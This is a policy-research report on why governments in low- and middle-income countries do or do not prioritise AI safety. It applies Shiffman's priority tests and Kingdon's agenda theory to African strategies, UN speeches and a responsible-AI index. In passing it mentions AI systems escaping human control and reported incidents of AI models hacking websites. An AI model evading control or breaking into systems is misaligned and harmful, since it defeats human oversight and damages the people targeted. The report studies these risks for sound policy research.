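# What moves governments outside the leading AI-developing states to prioritise AI safety

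## What does it mean for a government to prioritise AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most advanced systems. Most other countries use AI without producing the leading models, and their governments have to decide how much attention, legislation and money to devote to its dangers. In poorer countries, AI safety competes for all three with clinics, schools and power lines. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, cites the view that a continent without reliable electricity should not be talking about AI at all.

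To explain what moves these governments to prioritise AI safety, we first need to know what counts as prioritising it. People cite a president's speech, a strategy document, a statute or a staffed inspectorate as proof that a government takes AI safety seriously, but these are very different achievements.

### Getting onto the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get serious attention from those who govern. The American political scientist John Kingdon defined an agenda in 1984 as the list of problems that officials and the people around them take seriously at a given time. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* uses Roger Cobb and Charles Elder's distinction between the systemic agenda, which is what a society debates, and the institutional agenda, which is only what is "explicitly up for active and serious consideration" in government.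 In the American case, that means roughly a bill before a committee. Journalists and academics may therefore discuss AI risk for years without any ministry taking it up.

The standard account of how governments make policy starts with agenda-setting. *The six supposed stages of ‘the policy cycle’* (Milan, 2014) quotes a typical list of stages, which Norman Vig and Michael Kraft published in 1984 in a book on environmental policy: agenda-setting, policy formulation, legitimation (winning support for the policy and enacting it), implementation, evaluation, and revision or termination. Governments seldom follow these stages in order. Wyatt, in *Policy cycle models*, notes that since the mid-1980s scholars have increasingly rejected the cycle as too simple, but still thinks it is a useful guide for people who manage policy.

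A problem can reach any stage on this list without reaching the next. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a research review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes agenda-setting and adoption from implementation and evaluation. Many issues reach a government's agenda and never become policy, and many adopted policies fall short of their intended outcomes, so a place on the agenda is a fairly weak test of whether a government prioritises AI safety.

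### Three tests of political priority

A more demanding standard comes from research on global health. Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, wanted to know why some health causes attract leaders and money while others, such as pneumonia and malnutrition, attract little of either despite the great harm they do. Their own case was the international campaign against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which began in 1987 and had disappointed nearly everyone they interviewed. To say whether a cause had political priority, they needed to define it, and they set three tests:

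1. **Concern.** Political leaders express sustained concern about the problem, in public and in private.
2. **Policy.** The organisations and political systems they lead enact policies to address it.
3. **Resources.** Those same bodies provide resources in proportion to the severity of the problem.

Shiffman and Smith list factors that lead a government to pass the tests under four headings: actors, ideas, political contexts and the characteristics of the issue. They also warn that priority alone does not solve a problem. A government that passes all three tests can still fail because it lacks a policy that works or people able to carry it out.

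Shiffman and Smith had worldwide campaigns in mind, but a few months earlier Shiffman (2007) had set out a slightly stricter form of the same three tests for a single national government, in *Generating political priority for public health causes in developing countries*. Policies have to come out of "an authoritative decision-making process", which rules out a ministry's discussion paper. Budgets have to be both allocated and released, since a parliament can vote a sum that the treasury never pays out. With colleagues, he interviewed 124 people in five countries, and he rated the priority of reducing maternal deaths as very high in Honduras, high in Indonesia, moderate in India, and low in Guatemala and Nigeria. Priority is therefore a matter of degree, and the tests have no numerical cut-offs. Shiffman does not say, for example, how many years of speeches make concern "sustained", so two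 careful observers could disagree about a middling case.

Nigeria shows how a government can look committed and still get a low rating. In *The state of political priority for safe motherhood in Nigeria*, Shiffman and Okonofua (2007) found a health minister who publicly championed safe motherhood, a national reproductive health policy from 2001, a strategic framework from 2002, and in 2004 the first federal budget line for reproductive health. Yet the government had released only about US$800,000 for safe motherhood, in a country where as many as 60,000 women a year were dying of pregnancy-related complications. Federal officials could encourage state and local governments to act but could not command them, and with a few exceptions those governments paid the issue almost no attention.

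A Kenyan case shows that it also matters whose money is spent and which level of government acts. *Political Prioritisation for Performance-Based Financing at the County Level in Kenya* (Waithaka, Gilson and colleagues, 2023) follows a scheme to pay clinics in Kilifi county for meeting targets in maternal and child health. National officials gave the scheme sustained attention from 2015 to 2018 and secured donor funds. But the county governor took almost three years to sign the agreement, and the scheme ran for only four months before the donor money stopped. Kilifi never passed a law to continue it or contributed any money of its own. National attention and total spending alone would have suggested that the scheme was a priority. Waithaka and colleagues used Gill Walt and Lucy Gilson's amended version of the framework to ask whether policymakers had taken an authoritative decision or committed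 domestic resources, and found that the county had done neither. Similarly, an AI safety office that a foreign foundation pays for would not by itself show that the government prioritises AI safety.

Researchers have continued to use these ideas in health. *Building on momentum from the global campaigns* uses Shiffman's national version to study the prevention of stillbirths in Uganda, and *Crises are a perpetual restart* applies the Shiffman and Smith framework to maternal and newborn health in Somalia, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan. Applying the tests to AI is an analogy, however, and it is weakest on resources. Governments can count deaths in childbirth, at least roughly, and can estimate what bank customers lose to AI-assisted fraud. They have no comparable figure for the chance that a very capable system escapes human control, and experts disagree widely about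 it. Anyone who complains that a budget is out of proportion to that risk is therefore already taking a position on how large the risk is. For dangers that cross borders, there is also no agreed rule for setting one country's share of the effort.

### An invented case

Suppose Belmara is a lower-middle-income country with 30 million people and no sizeable AI company. Its president speaks about AI at an international summit, warning of faked election videos and of machines that their makers cannot control. She raises the subject again when she opens parliament, and again the following year. She also presses her ministers about it in cabinet. Belmara easily passes the concern test, including the part about private concern, which outsiders usually cannot see.

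The digital ministry then drafts a bill that would require public agencies to test any AI system before using it to decide who receives welfare payments, and would make someone responsible for handling attacks on the power grid by AI-assisted hackers. The finance ministry objects to the cost, and the bill never reaches a vote. Belmara does publish a national AI strategy with a chapter on trustworthy AI, but the chapter is not binding and sets no deadlines, so Belmara fails the policy test.

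The budget allocates the equivalent of US$200,000 to AI oversight, but the treasury releases none of it. One official works on the subject half-time. Criminals using cloned voices take an estimated US$40 million from Belmaran bank customers in one year. The resources for oversight are too small for the fraud problem alone, whatever one believes about machines escaping control.

A foreign journalist who relied on the president's speeches would report that Belmara's government leads on AI safety. A Belmaran pensioner who had lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam would find that hard to believe, though both would have their facts right. If parliament passed the bill next year but the treasury still withheld the money, Belmara's record on AI safety would be much like Nigeria's past record on safe motherhood.

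### Deployment risks and frontier risks

The tests have to be applied to a specific problem, and "AI safety" can refer to several. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners working on AI in Africa, uses the term in more than one sense. At one point it defines AI safety as a scientific field concerned with the risks and harms of frontier models, those at the leading edge of what is technically possible. A footnote instead defines it as the prevention of any unintended harm from AI systems, from technical failures to large social and economic effects. Yet the paper's list of risks starts with malicious use, which the footnote's definition excludes because the harm is intended. The same footnote separates safety from two narrower terms, AI security and alignment. AI security protects models, data and infrastructure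 against interference and also covers the use of AI in cyber-defence. Alignment is the technical work of making a system's objectives and behaviour match what people want.

In the wide sense, AI safety covers serious harm from AI, whether it comes from malfunction, misuse or wider social effects. This sense is the useful one for studying governments because officials do not sort their problems by academic field. Who gets to define the term is disputed.

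Deployment risk is the risk of harm from the use of existing AI systems in a society. It includes fraud, disinformation, surveillance and the wrongful denial of welfare. Segun and colleagues give several African examples. Altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections. Before Ghana's recent presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its social media posts, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, banned the accounts. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which worried activists who distrusted the government because of its human rights record.

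Frontier risk is the risk of harm from the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, such as large cyberattacks, help with building weapons, or loss of human control. "Frontier" refers to the systems' capability, so a frontier risk need not be distant in time.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if developers withdrew their most advanced models tomorrow. Criminals would still use cloned voices to empty bank accounts, because older and cheaper tools are good enough for that. The danger of losing control over an exceptionally capable system would shrink or disappear. Some harms are hard to classify, especially cyberattacks, which range from petty crime with ordinary tools to an assault on a national grid that only the strongest systems could help to mount.

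Other writers divide AI risks differently, so their findings do not map exactly onto deployment and frontier risk. Segun and colleagues divide risks by time, into immediate and remote. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" safety, which concerns near-term and fairly tractable harms from existing systems, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of AI-enabled power, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Proximate safety is close to deployment risk. Structural safety overlaps with frontier risk but is wider, because power can concentrate in a few firms even if no system escapes human control. Iluobe and Selvan also point out that the two kinds of harm can worsen each other. For example, widespread disinformation can weaken the oversight a country would need against larger dangers.

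The division matters because the two kinds of risk ask different things of a government. A parliament can regulate its own welfare agency, its banks and to some extent the platforms its citizens use. It has much less hold over a developer on another continent, and for frontier risk it must rely more on preparation at home and on agreements with other states. Some illustrations of what might count as passing each test:

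| Test | Deployment risk | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Leaders return again and again to AI-assisted fraud or faked election material | Leaders keep raising AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, at home and in diplomacy |
| Policy | A law makes agencies test AI systems before using them to decide benefits | The cabinet adopts an emergency plan for a major AI-enabled attack, or parliament ratifies an international agreement |
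| Resources | A regulator has the staff and money to inspect systems and handle complaints | A cyber response team and negotiators have enough money and expertise to do the work |

The claim that a government "ignores AI safety" could therefore mean at least six things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments give comparatively little attention to AI safety. But they rate the safety content of Nigeria's national AI strategy as high and note that it includes a formal risk assessment framework, so it would be unfair to say that Nigeria ignores deployment risk. The claim is stronger for frontier risk, because Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained engagement with structural concerns, including the risks of increasingly capable systems, in the speeches and strategies they read. They note that they coded how governments present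 AI in public, not what those governments carry out. Their ratings bear on the concern test and on written policy, but cannot show whether governments delivered the funding.

### Which governments

The governments in question are those of low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) without a leading AI developer. An LMIC is any country whose national income per person is below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income economy. China is below that threshold but is excluded because it has a leading AI developer.

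India is a borderline case. It counts as an LMIC, and much of the AI its citizens use comes from abroad, but its government wants to expand computing capacity and develop domestic models. An official in Delhi considering a safety rule has to think about Indian firms that hope to compete with the leaders. An official in Lusaka has fewer such firms to consider, so evidence from India may not apply to Zambia.

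Singapore, Barbados and Australia are high-income countries and serve only as comparisons, to help separate the effect of having no leading developer from the effect of having little money. Singapore was among the governments that set up AI safety institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, as Segun and colleagues recount.

The LMIC group is very mixed, ranging from Brazil to Malawi. Iluobe and Selvan, like Segun and colleagues, write only about Africa, and a pattern that holds across African governments may not hold in Latin America or South-East Asia.

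## How much priority does AI safety have now?

Governments in low- and middle-income countries now talk about AI a great deal and have begun to write policies on its risks, though most of these policies are not binding. How much they spend on AI safety is largely unknown. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Africa, and more of it covers statements and policy documents than spending.

### What leaders say

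Almost every government addresses the United Nations (UN) General Assembly each September, so the number of speeches that mention AI is a rough measure of attention to AI. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations mentioned AI in 2026 and that only five had done so four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the podcast host Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned it in 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

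The gap between 128 and 135 is small, and could come from when each count stopped or which words counted as a mention. The baselines matter more. Rahman's comparison starts in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so much of the rise he describes may only reflect that people in general had started talking about AI. Gill's figures show that most of the rise came between the 2025 and 2026 debates. He linked this increase to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites.

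Both totals include rich countries, but only about a third of the UN's 193 members are high-income, so about sixty LMICs must have mentioned AI even if every rich country did too. A president who promises that AI will double the maize harvest counts the same as one who warns that nobody will be able to control it. Gill said the 135 had mentioned AI "including its risks", but he gave no separate figure for risks. The developing countries in the Reuters report wanted a larger role in making the rules, which a government can want for purely commercial reasons. One speech a year in New York is also weak evidence of sustained concern.

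In a July 2026 essay, Iluobe and Selvan come closer to measuring concern because they read what governments said. They gathered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, all from occasions where AI was a central subject. They read each text in full and coded it by hand, because they judged that the documents were too few and too varied in length, genre and language for topic-sorting software to give stable results. They put each government in one of three groups. "Development Champions" present AI mainly as an engine of growth and pay little attention to risk. "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics, regulation and responsible use, while "Strategic Balancers" combine strong ambitions for growth with serious discussion of governance.

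They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each on its tone, on how strongly it presents AI as a driver of development, on how prominent safety and risk are in it, and on how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. Their safety ratings for both sets of documents were as follows:

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group (speeches) |
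|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
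| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | No rating | No rating |
| Uganda | No rating | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

Of the ten states, only Morocco has speeches that rate high on safety. The other nine states' speeches all rate high on development, while Morocco's rate lower. Speeches from Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda rate lowest on safety. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

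When governments did raise dangers, these were mostly disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan class all of these as proximate rather than structural safety, a distinction that, as far as they know, is not established in the field.

Nine states have a rating in both columns. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), safety is treated more seriously in the strategy than in the speeches, and the reverse is true only in South Africa. A plausible reason is that officials and consultants draft strategies by consulting international models, while leaders give speeches to audiences they hope will invest. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain aspirations beyond what a government can carry out in the near term. The speeches, which are less encouraging than the strategies, are therefore probably the better guide for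 the concern test.

The ratings should be treated with some caution. They rest on thirty-five documents from eleven sources, about three each, so a single speech at a data-protection conference could shift a country's grade. Iluobe and Selvan do not list the documents or report that a second person coded them, so readers cannot check whether someone else would also have rated Ghana "medium". They also left out some material because of language and translation problems. Because they chose occasions devoted to AI, their corpus shows what leaders stress when discussing AI but not how often they choose to discuss it, and a prime minister who gave one thoughtful speech on AI risk in three years could still rate high.

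The essay also contradicts itself in places. The number of countries whose strategies it covers is twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the method section and the table. The text lists Ethiopia among the countries that focus much more on adoption and economic opportunity, but the table rates Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety, the same as Kenya's. The text may be referring to Ethiopia's speeches, which do rate low.

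A bigger problem is that the safety column covers ethics and governance in general, so a strategy with a long chapter on data protection could rate high without mentioning dangerous capabilities. The line between proximate and structural concerns is also blurred. Iluobe and Selvan cite Kenya's strategy as a prominent case of proximate concern, but it discusses data colonialism (foreign firms profiting from a country's data) and the power of platforms, which both look structural by their own definition. They may therefore understate how much attention African governments pay to concentrated power. They seem less likely to have overlooked much discussion of AI systems escaping human control.

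Even if half the grades were one step out, the main pattern would survive: these governments talk much more about growth than about danger.

### What governments have put in writing

National AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of these governments have had little time to turn a strategy into law, so their strategies are often the best available evidence for the policy test.

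All 13 national strategies in Iluobe and Selvan's table rate high on development. On safety, two rate high, four medium-high, one medium and six low. Iluobe and Selvan argue that governments put safety second because they want to catch up economically. That may well be true in general, but if all 13 governments equally want to catch up, that desire cannot explain why Nigeria takes risk seriously in its strategy and Senegal does not.

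Careless drafting does not explain the difference. Iluobe and Selvan rate 12 of the 13 strategies "substantive" on institutional detail, including five of the six that rate low on safety. The governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia and Benin were able to write detailed plans for AI, but chose to put the detail in areas other than safety.

These 13 countries are also the front-runners. Iluobe and Selvan point out that the great majority of African states have no national AI strategy or framework, so the continent as a whole probably does worse. And a strategy seldom creates a duty that a court or regulator could enforce.

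The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, covers far more countries. Its second edition, published in 2026, compares 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The centre recruited researchers and reviewers through an open call that attracted over 1,000 applicants, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The researchers and reviewers collected evidence on 17 policy topics, from children's rights to public procurement. On each topic they looked for a framework, anything from a statute to a voluntary guideline, and for signs that someone had put it into practice.

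According to the centre's press release on Zawya, a business news site, there was evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in only 45% of such cases in the Global South. The Global South is not quite the same group as LMICs, since the term often includes China and some rich Gulf states.

Governments in the Global South are adopting policies quickly. Between the first and second editions, the average number of topics on which they had a framework rose 88%, from 2.5 to 4.7. In the Global North it rose 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. The South's percentage increase was larger because it started from so little, but the absolute gap grew slightly, from 5.7 topics to 6.4. 78% of the Southern cases are non-binding, compared with 42% of the Northern ones. These averages imply that a Southern government has something in writing on fewer than five of the 17 topics,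 with evidence of implementation on about two and a binding rule on about one.

The Global Index on Responsible AI's *Oportunidades y riesgos relacionados con la IA* (2026), a slide presentation of the results, gives worldwide figures for the four of the index's 17 topics that fall under "trust and safety". Some 51% of countries have a framework on safety and security, 49% on impact assessments, 43% on redress for people harmed, and 36% on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. Thirty-one countries, or 23%, have no framework of any kind. Governments have done more about the technical soundness of systems than about their use for fraud and propaganda, although voters are probably more aware of the misuse. None of the 17 topics deals specifically with weapons, loss of control or the most advanced models, so the index is of little use for judging frontier risk.

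The danger may come from the government itself. The index's researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. A state could therefore score well for its regulation of companies while its police use facial recognition that no outsider can examine.

The index may underrate small ministries that publish little, because researchers can find evidence of implementation only where it has been documented. The centre, which campaigns for stronger governance, also describes the index as a "research and advocacy initiative". The white paper by Segun and colleagues came from the same think tank, so the two should not count as independent evidence that African governments do too little.

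Africa has the lowest average score of any region, about 22 out of 100, against roughly 35 for the world. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27, so money, or something that goes with it, clearly helps. But some low- and middle-income countries do well for their region. On the index's slides, Brazil leads South and Central America, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica lead the Caribbean, and the Kyrgyz Republic is third in Asia and Oceania, behind Australia and Japan. In the Arab world, Egypt ranks 48th overall and Jordan 49th, according to Sada El-Balad's news report *مصر تتصدر الدول العربية في حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي المسؤول*, ahead of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are much richer.

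Nigeria does well by either measure. It ranks 38th in the world and first in Africa, and its highest score, 63.45, is for trust and safety, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria ranks first in Africa, 38th globally in responsible AI index*. Its lowest, 23.65, is for the government's own use of AI in public services. The same article places South Africa second in Africa and 77th in the world, which cannot be right if Egypt is 48th.

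Iluobe and Selvan's essay rates Egypt's strategy low on safety and Morocco's high, whereas the index ranks Egypt 15 places above Morocco. These results may be compatible, because the index's overall rank also reflects labour protection, AI literacy and the work of civil society groups, among other things. Its evidence also stops in September 2025, while Iluobe and Selvan read documents available up to mid-2026. Egypt could have a broad set of AI policies that say little about danger.

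### Money and staff

There is much less evidence on the resources governments commit to AI safety than there was for safe motherhood in Nigeria. The index's published results show whether there are signs of implementation, but not what it cost. The most visible sign of spending is therefore the existence of public bodies with a mandate for AI safety.

AI safety institutes began in rich countries. Segun and colleagues list Singapore, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada as founding them after the Bletchley Park summit. India, the borderline case among low- and middle-income countries, is the main exception. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, designed as a network of universities and other research organisations.

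In August 2025, Segun and colleagues reported that no African state had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kenya had nonetheless joined the international network of AI safety institutes. The continent's computer security incident response teams could handle some AI-assisted attacks. Only 26.8% of the African states for which the researchers had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

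Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of a little over a million people, has since gone further, at least on paper. On 27 October 2026 its standards authority and an organisation called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. The authority provides leadership and expertise in standards, while AICE Africa handles technical work and training, allAfrica reports. The partners propose a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while accounting for African languages, data and infrastructure. They also plan to train auditors and regulators and publish a baseline report on African AI standards for regulators and businesses, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper.

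So far the authority has mostly stated what it intends to do. The centre's first job is to modernise the authority's own operations, partly through an AI platform for handling certification and inspections, which contributes only indirectly to AI safety. The partners may later certify other organisations' systems, but first they need validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Neither news report gives the number of staff or the budget. Almost all the planned work concerns deployment risk, meaning whether a system works reliably and fairly for the people who use it. If the laboratory opens with a line in the national budget, Eswatini could reasonably claim to pass the resources test for that kind of risk.

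Other African initiatives have "safety" in their names but are not government bodies. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance run the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with funding from the Canadian and British governments. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in India in February 2026, is led by civil society groups and includes fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Global Center on AI Governance is also the secretariat for a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. These initiatives may influence governments and train people whom governments later hire, but they are not evidence that any LMIC treasury has paid for AI safety.

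Other LMICs may have small, little-noticed AI safety units inside ministries, data protection authorities or standards bodies. Even a full list of such units would miss part of the effort. The UN Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on the agency's work with eleven countries and territories, concludes that officials make many of the most consequential decisions about AI outside policy frameworks, in procurement offices, vendor contracts, software updates and everyday choices made without guidance.

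A hospital manager who refuses to buy a diagnostic tool until the vendor has tested it on local patients is contributing to AI safety, but no budget will list her hours under that heading. A ministry with a well-rated strategy, on the other hand, may sign whatever contract the vendor sends. Measuring what governments spend on deployment risk would require reading the contracts and interviewing the people who sign them. UNDP's eleven countries and territories had all engaged with its programme on AI trust and safety, so their officials may well take more care over purchasing decisions than most.

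## Which theories explain how issues reach a government's agenda?

Nigeria's AI strategy takes safety seriously and Senegal's hardly does, although both governments want growth. Researchers in political science and public health have built several theories to explain why leaders take up one problem and not another, as distinct from which problems they should take up. Health ministries have many methods for deciding what they should fund, but these methods largely leave out politics, according to *How Intersectoral Priority Setting Can Support Action on Social Determinants of Health*, a case study of Pakistan's federal health ministry.

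Two approaches dominate research on how health issues reach a government's agenda. John Kingdon's multiple streams theory describes the process, while the frameworks of Jeremy Shiffman and his colleagues list conditions that make success more likely.

### Kingdon's multiple streams

In Kingdon's theory, three kinds of activity, which he called streams, go on at once in government. He did not think that governments usually notice a problem, search for answers and pick the best one. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) traces the theory to earlier work on "organised anarchies", settings where people have unclear preferences and too little time, and keep coming and going.

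In the problem stream, people argue about which social conditions the government should address. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, is merely a condition while everyone regards it as bad luck. It becomes a problem when statistics, a shocking event or complaints about an existing programme persuade officials that they should act.

In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often before anyone has a problem that the proposals could solve. They criticise and revise one another's ideas in what Kingdon called a "primeval soup". The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to approve them.

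The politics stream consists of the national mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government. Together these affect how willing leaders are to listen.

The three streams are partly independent, so a country can have a well-known problem and a good proposal for years without acting. An issue can advance when a policy window opens, a short period when conditions favour action. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in the cause, then has to connect the proposal to the problem and present both to politicians who are ready to act.

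Belmara is the invented country whose finance ministry blocked a bill on testing welfare software. The official who drafted the bill spends two years making it cheaper by having all agencies share one testing team. Meanwhile, an audit finds that the software has wrongly cut off 9,000 pensioners, and an election then brings in a party that campaigned on pensions. The official takes the cheaper bill and the audit to the new welfare minister in her first month, and the cabinet takes up the bill. If the official had waited another year, the government might already have promised the money to someone else.

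To show that this happened, a researcher would need drafts of the bill from before the election, evidence that ministers had read the audit, and a named person who brought the two together. It is harder to establish that there was a window, because anyone who knows when a law passed can usually find an event shortly before it to call a window, and windows that closed without result are easily missed unless someone looks for them.

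Schiff applied the theory to 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government collected from 2016 to 2020, coding the problems, solutions, events and statistics in each. Ethical concerns came up often in general statements, but the vast majority of the events and statistics concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other states. Most of the solutions were familiar, such as research funding and training for skilled workers.

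Kingdon's conditions for a proposal's survival offer a possible explanation. Privacy received much attention, perhaps because engineers can offer technical fixes for it. Plans to reduce inequality may have clashed with what American policymakers considered acceptable. Schiff calls these explanations preliminary. His study covers only part of Kingdon's theory, because strategy documents show which problems and solutions a government has written down but seldom show who linked the two or whether a policy window was open. The study also concerns a government with leading AI developers on its own territory.

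Kingdon derived the theory from case studies in the United States. *Slaying the Dragon of Corruption* (2024), which applies it to anti-corruption policy in Kenya, notes that there is little empirical evidence that the theory applies in Africa.

### Shiffman and Smith's eleven factors

Shiffman and Smith drew on research into social movements, international networks and national policy communities to identify 11 factors that should help a worldwide campaign win political priority. They then used the factors to analyse the campaign for safe motherhood. The table gives the claim about each factor, with an example of what the factor might look like in a worldwide campaign for AI safety.

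| Factor | Leaders are more likely to give an issue priority if... | Possible observation for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor power** | | |
| 1. Policy community cohesion | the people and organisations working on it hold together | Advocates in different countries give governments the same advice |
| 2. Leadership | it has champions who can unite that community | Rival organisations accept one person as their spokesperson |
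| 3. Guiding institutions | an effective body has a mandate to lead the effort | One international body coordinates the campaign and others follow its plan |
| 4. Civil society mobilisation | grassroots organisations press for action | Trade unions and consumer groups lobby over AI harms |
| **Ideas** | | |
| 5. Internal frame | advocates agree on its definition, causes and solutions | Advocates interviewed separately describe the same problem and remedy |
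| 6. External frame | its public portrayal resonates with those who control resources | Officials find one version of a briefing more persuasive than another |
| **Political contexts** | | |
| 7. Policy windows | conditions align for a time in its favour | A UN conference obliges leaders to decide on AI rules by a set date |
| 8. Global governance structure | shared norms and institutions support joint action | States follow a treaty on AI, and a body enforces it |
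| **Issue characteristics** | | |
| 9. Credible indicators | clear measures show how severe it is and track progress | Banks and ministries accept the same yearly figure for AI-assisted fraud |
| 10. Severity | it does great harm compared with other problems | Deaths or losses from AI exceed those from problems that already have budgets |
| 11. Effective interventions | the remedy is clear, simple, cheap and backed by evidence | Trials show that a cheap test prevents wrongful denials of welfare |

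Some of the factors overlap. Shiffman and Smith explain cohesion partly by agreement on how to solve the problem, which is also part of the internal frame. A researcher could easily count the same agreement twice in a campaign's favour.

The external frame is the hardest factor to observe fairly. If the only evidence that a frame resonated is that leaders acted, resonance will match action in every case by definition. Evidence of resonance has to come from before the decision or from a source independent of it.

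Shiffman and Smith say that probably none of the factors is necessary or sufficient. AIDS attracted great political support even though campaigners quarrelled, and polio eradication kept its funding even though polio by then caused little disease compared with many other conditions. They maintain that each factor helps, other things being equal. This is sensible, but it makes the framework hard to refute, because it is consistent with a campaign that wins without a leader and with one that loses despite having a very good leader.

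### A list for national governments

The 11 factors describe campaigns to influence leaders across the world. Shiffman's list of nine factors, drawn from his comparison of maternal health policy in five countries, is a better starting point for explaining why one government acts. He grouped them under transnational influence, domestic advocacy and the national political environment. The last column again gives illustrative examples for AI safety.

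| Factor | Claim | Effect on priority | Possible observation in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transnational influence** | | | |
| 1. Norm promotion | International agencies promote a norm that the harm is unacceptable | + | UN officials press the government to test AI before using it on citizens |
| 2. Resource provision | International agencies supply money and technical help | + | Foreign funds or advisers arrive for AI safety work |
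| **Domestic advocacy** | | | |
| 3. Policy community cohesion | National advocates act as one political force | + | Researchers, officials and consumer groups send parliament a joint demand |
| 4. Political champions | A respected and capable person takes up the cause | + | A minister raises it in cabinet and fights for its budget |
| 5. Credible indicators | Advocates have evidence and use it strategically | + | Advocates take the central bank's fraud figures to ministers |
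| 6. Focusing events | Advocates organise forums that attract national attention | + | The president opens a national conference on AI safety |
| 7. Clear policy solutions | Leaders see that they can overcome the problem | + | A ministry has a draft rule with a cost estimate |
| **National political environment** | | | |
| 8. Political transitions | Political change gives new people power over the agenda | + or − | A new government replaces the officials in charge of AI |
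| 9. Competing priorities | Other causes draw attention away | − | The finance ministry moves the AI regulator's money to clinics |

In most writing on agenda-setting, including Kingdon's, a "focusing event" is something sudden, such as a disaster. Shiffman's examples are instead events that advocates planned, including a conference in Nairobi and a march to the Taj Mahal. Studies could therefore count both a deepfake scandal and a planned summit as focusing events, so researchers need to check what each study means by the term before combining results.

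Another problem with political transitions is that they can help or hurt, so almost any outcome that follows one will fit. Shiffman could say in hindsight whether each transition had helped or hurt, but the list gives no rule for telling in advance. The factor would be more useful if it came with a condition, for example that a transition helps when it gives advocates allies in office.

The list includes neither an issue's severity nor the way advocates frame it. Researchers have since applied both lists to single countries, though Shiffman and Smith meant theirs for worldwide campaigns.

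### Later changes

Gill Walt and Lucy Gilson, two specialists in health policy, applied the 11 factors to published studies of agenda-setting to find out how well they organised the evidence. Walt and Gilson (2014), in *Can frameworks inform knowledge about health policy processes?*, proposed several amendments, which Waithaka and colleagues set out in their study of Kilifi county:

- "Guiding institutions" became "guiding organisations". The word "institution" can mean either a body with staff or a set of rules, and Walt and Gilson moved the rules, formal and informal, to political contexts.
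- Governance structures now include national ones as well as global ones.
- Conflict over the issue became a characteristic of the issue itself.
- History became part of the political context.
- A separate heading records the outcome, meaning whether there has been an authoritative decision or an allocation of resources.

The change to governance matters a great deal for AI because the original factor left out national law, which determines whether a data protection authority may inspect a bank's software. Recording the outcome separately is also good practice because it makes researchers state what they are trying to explain.

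Conflict over an issue can make it harder for a government to prioritise it, but can also arise because the government has started to do so. For example, AI companies may fight a safety bill because ministers have begun to take it seriously.

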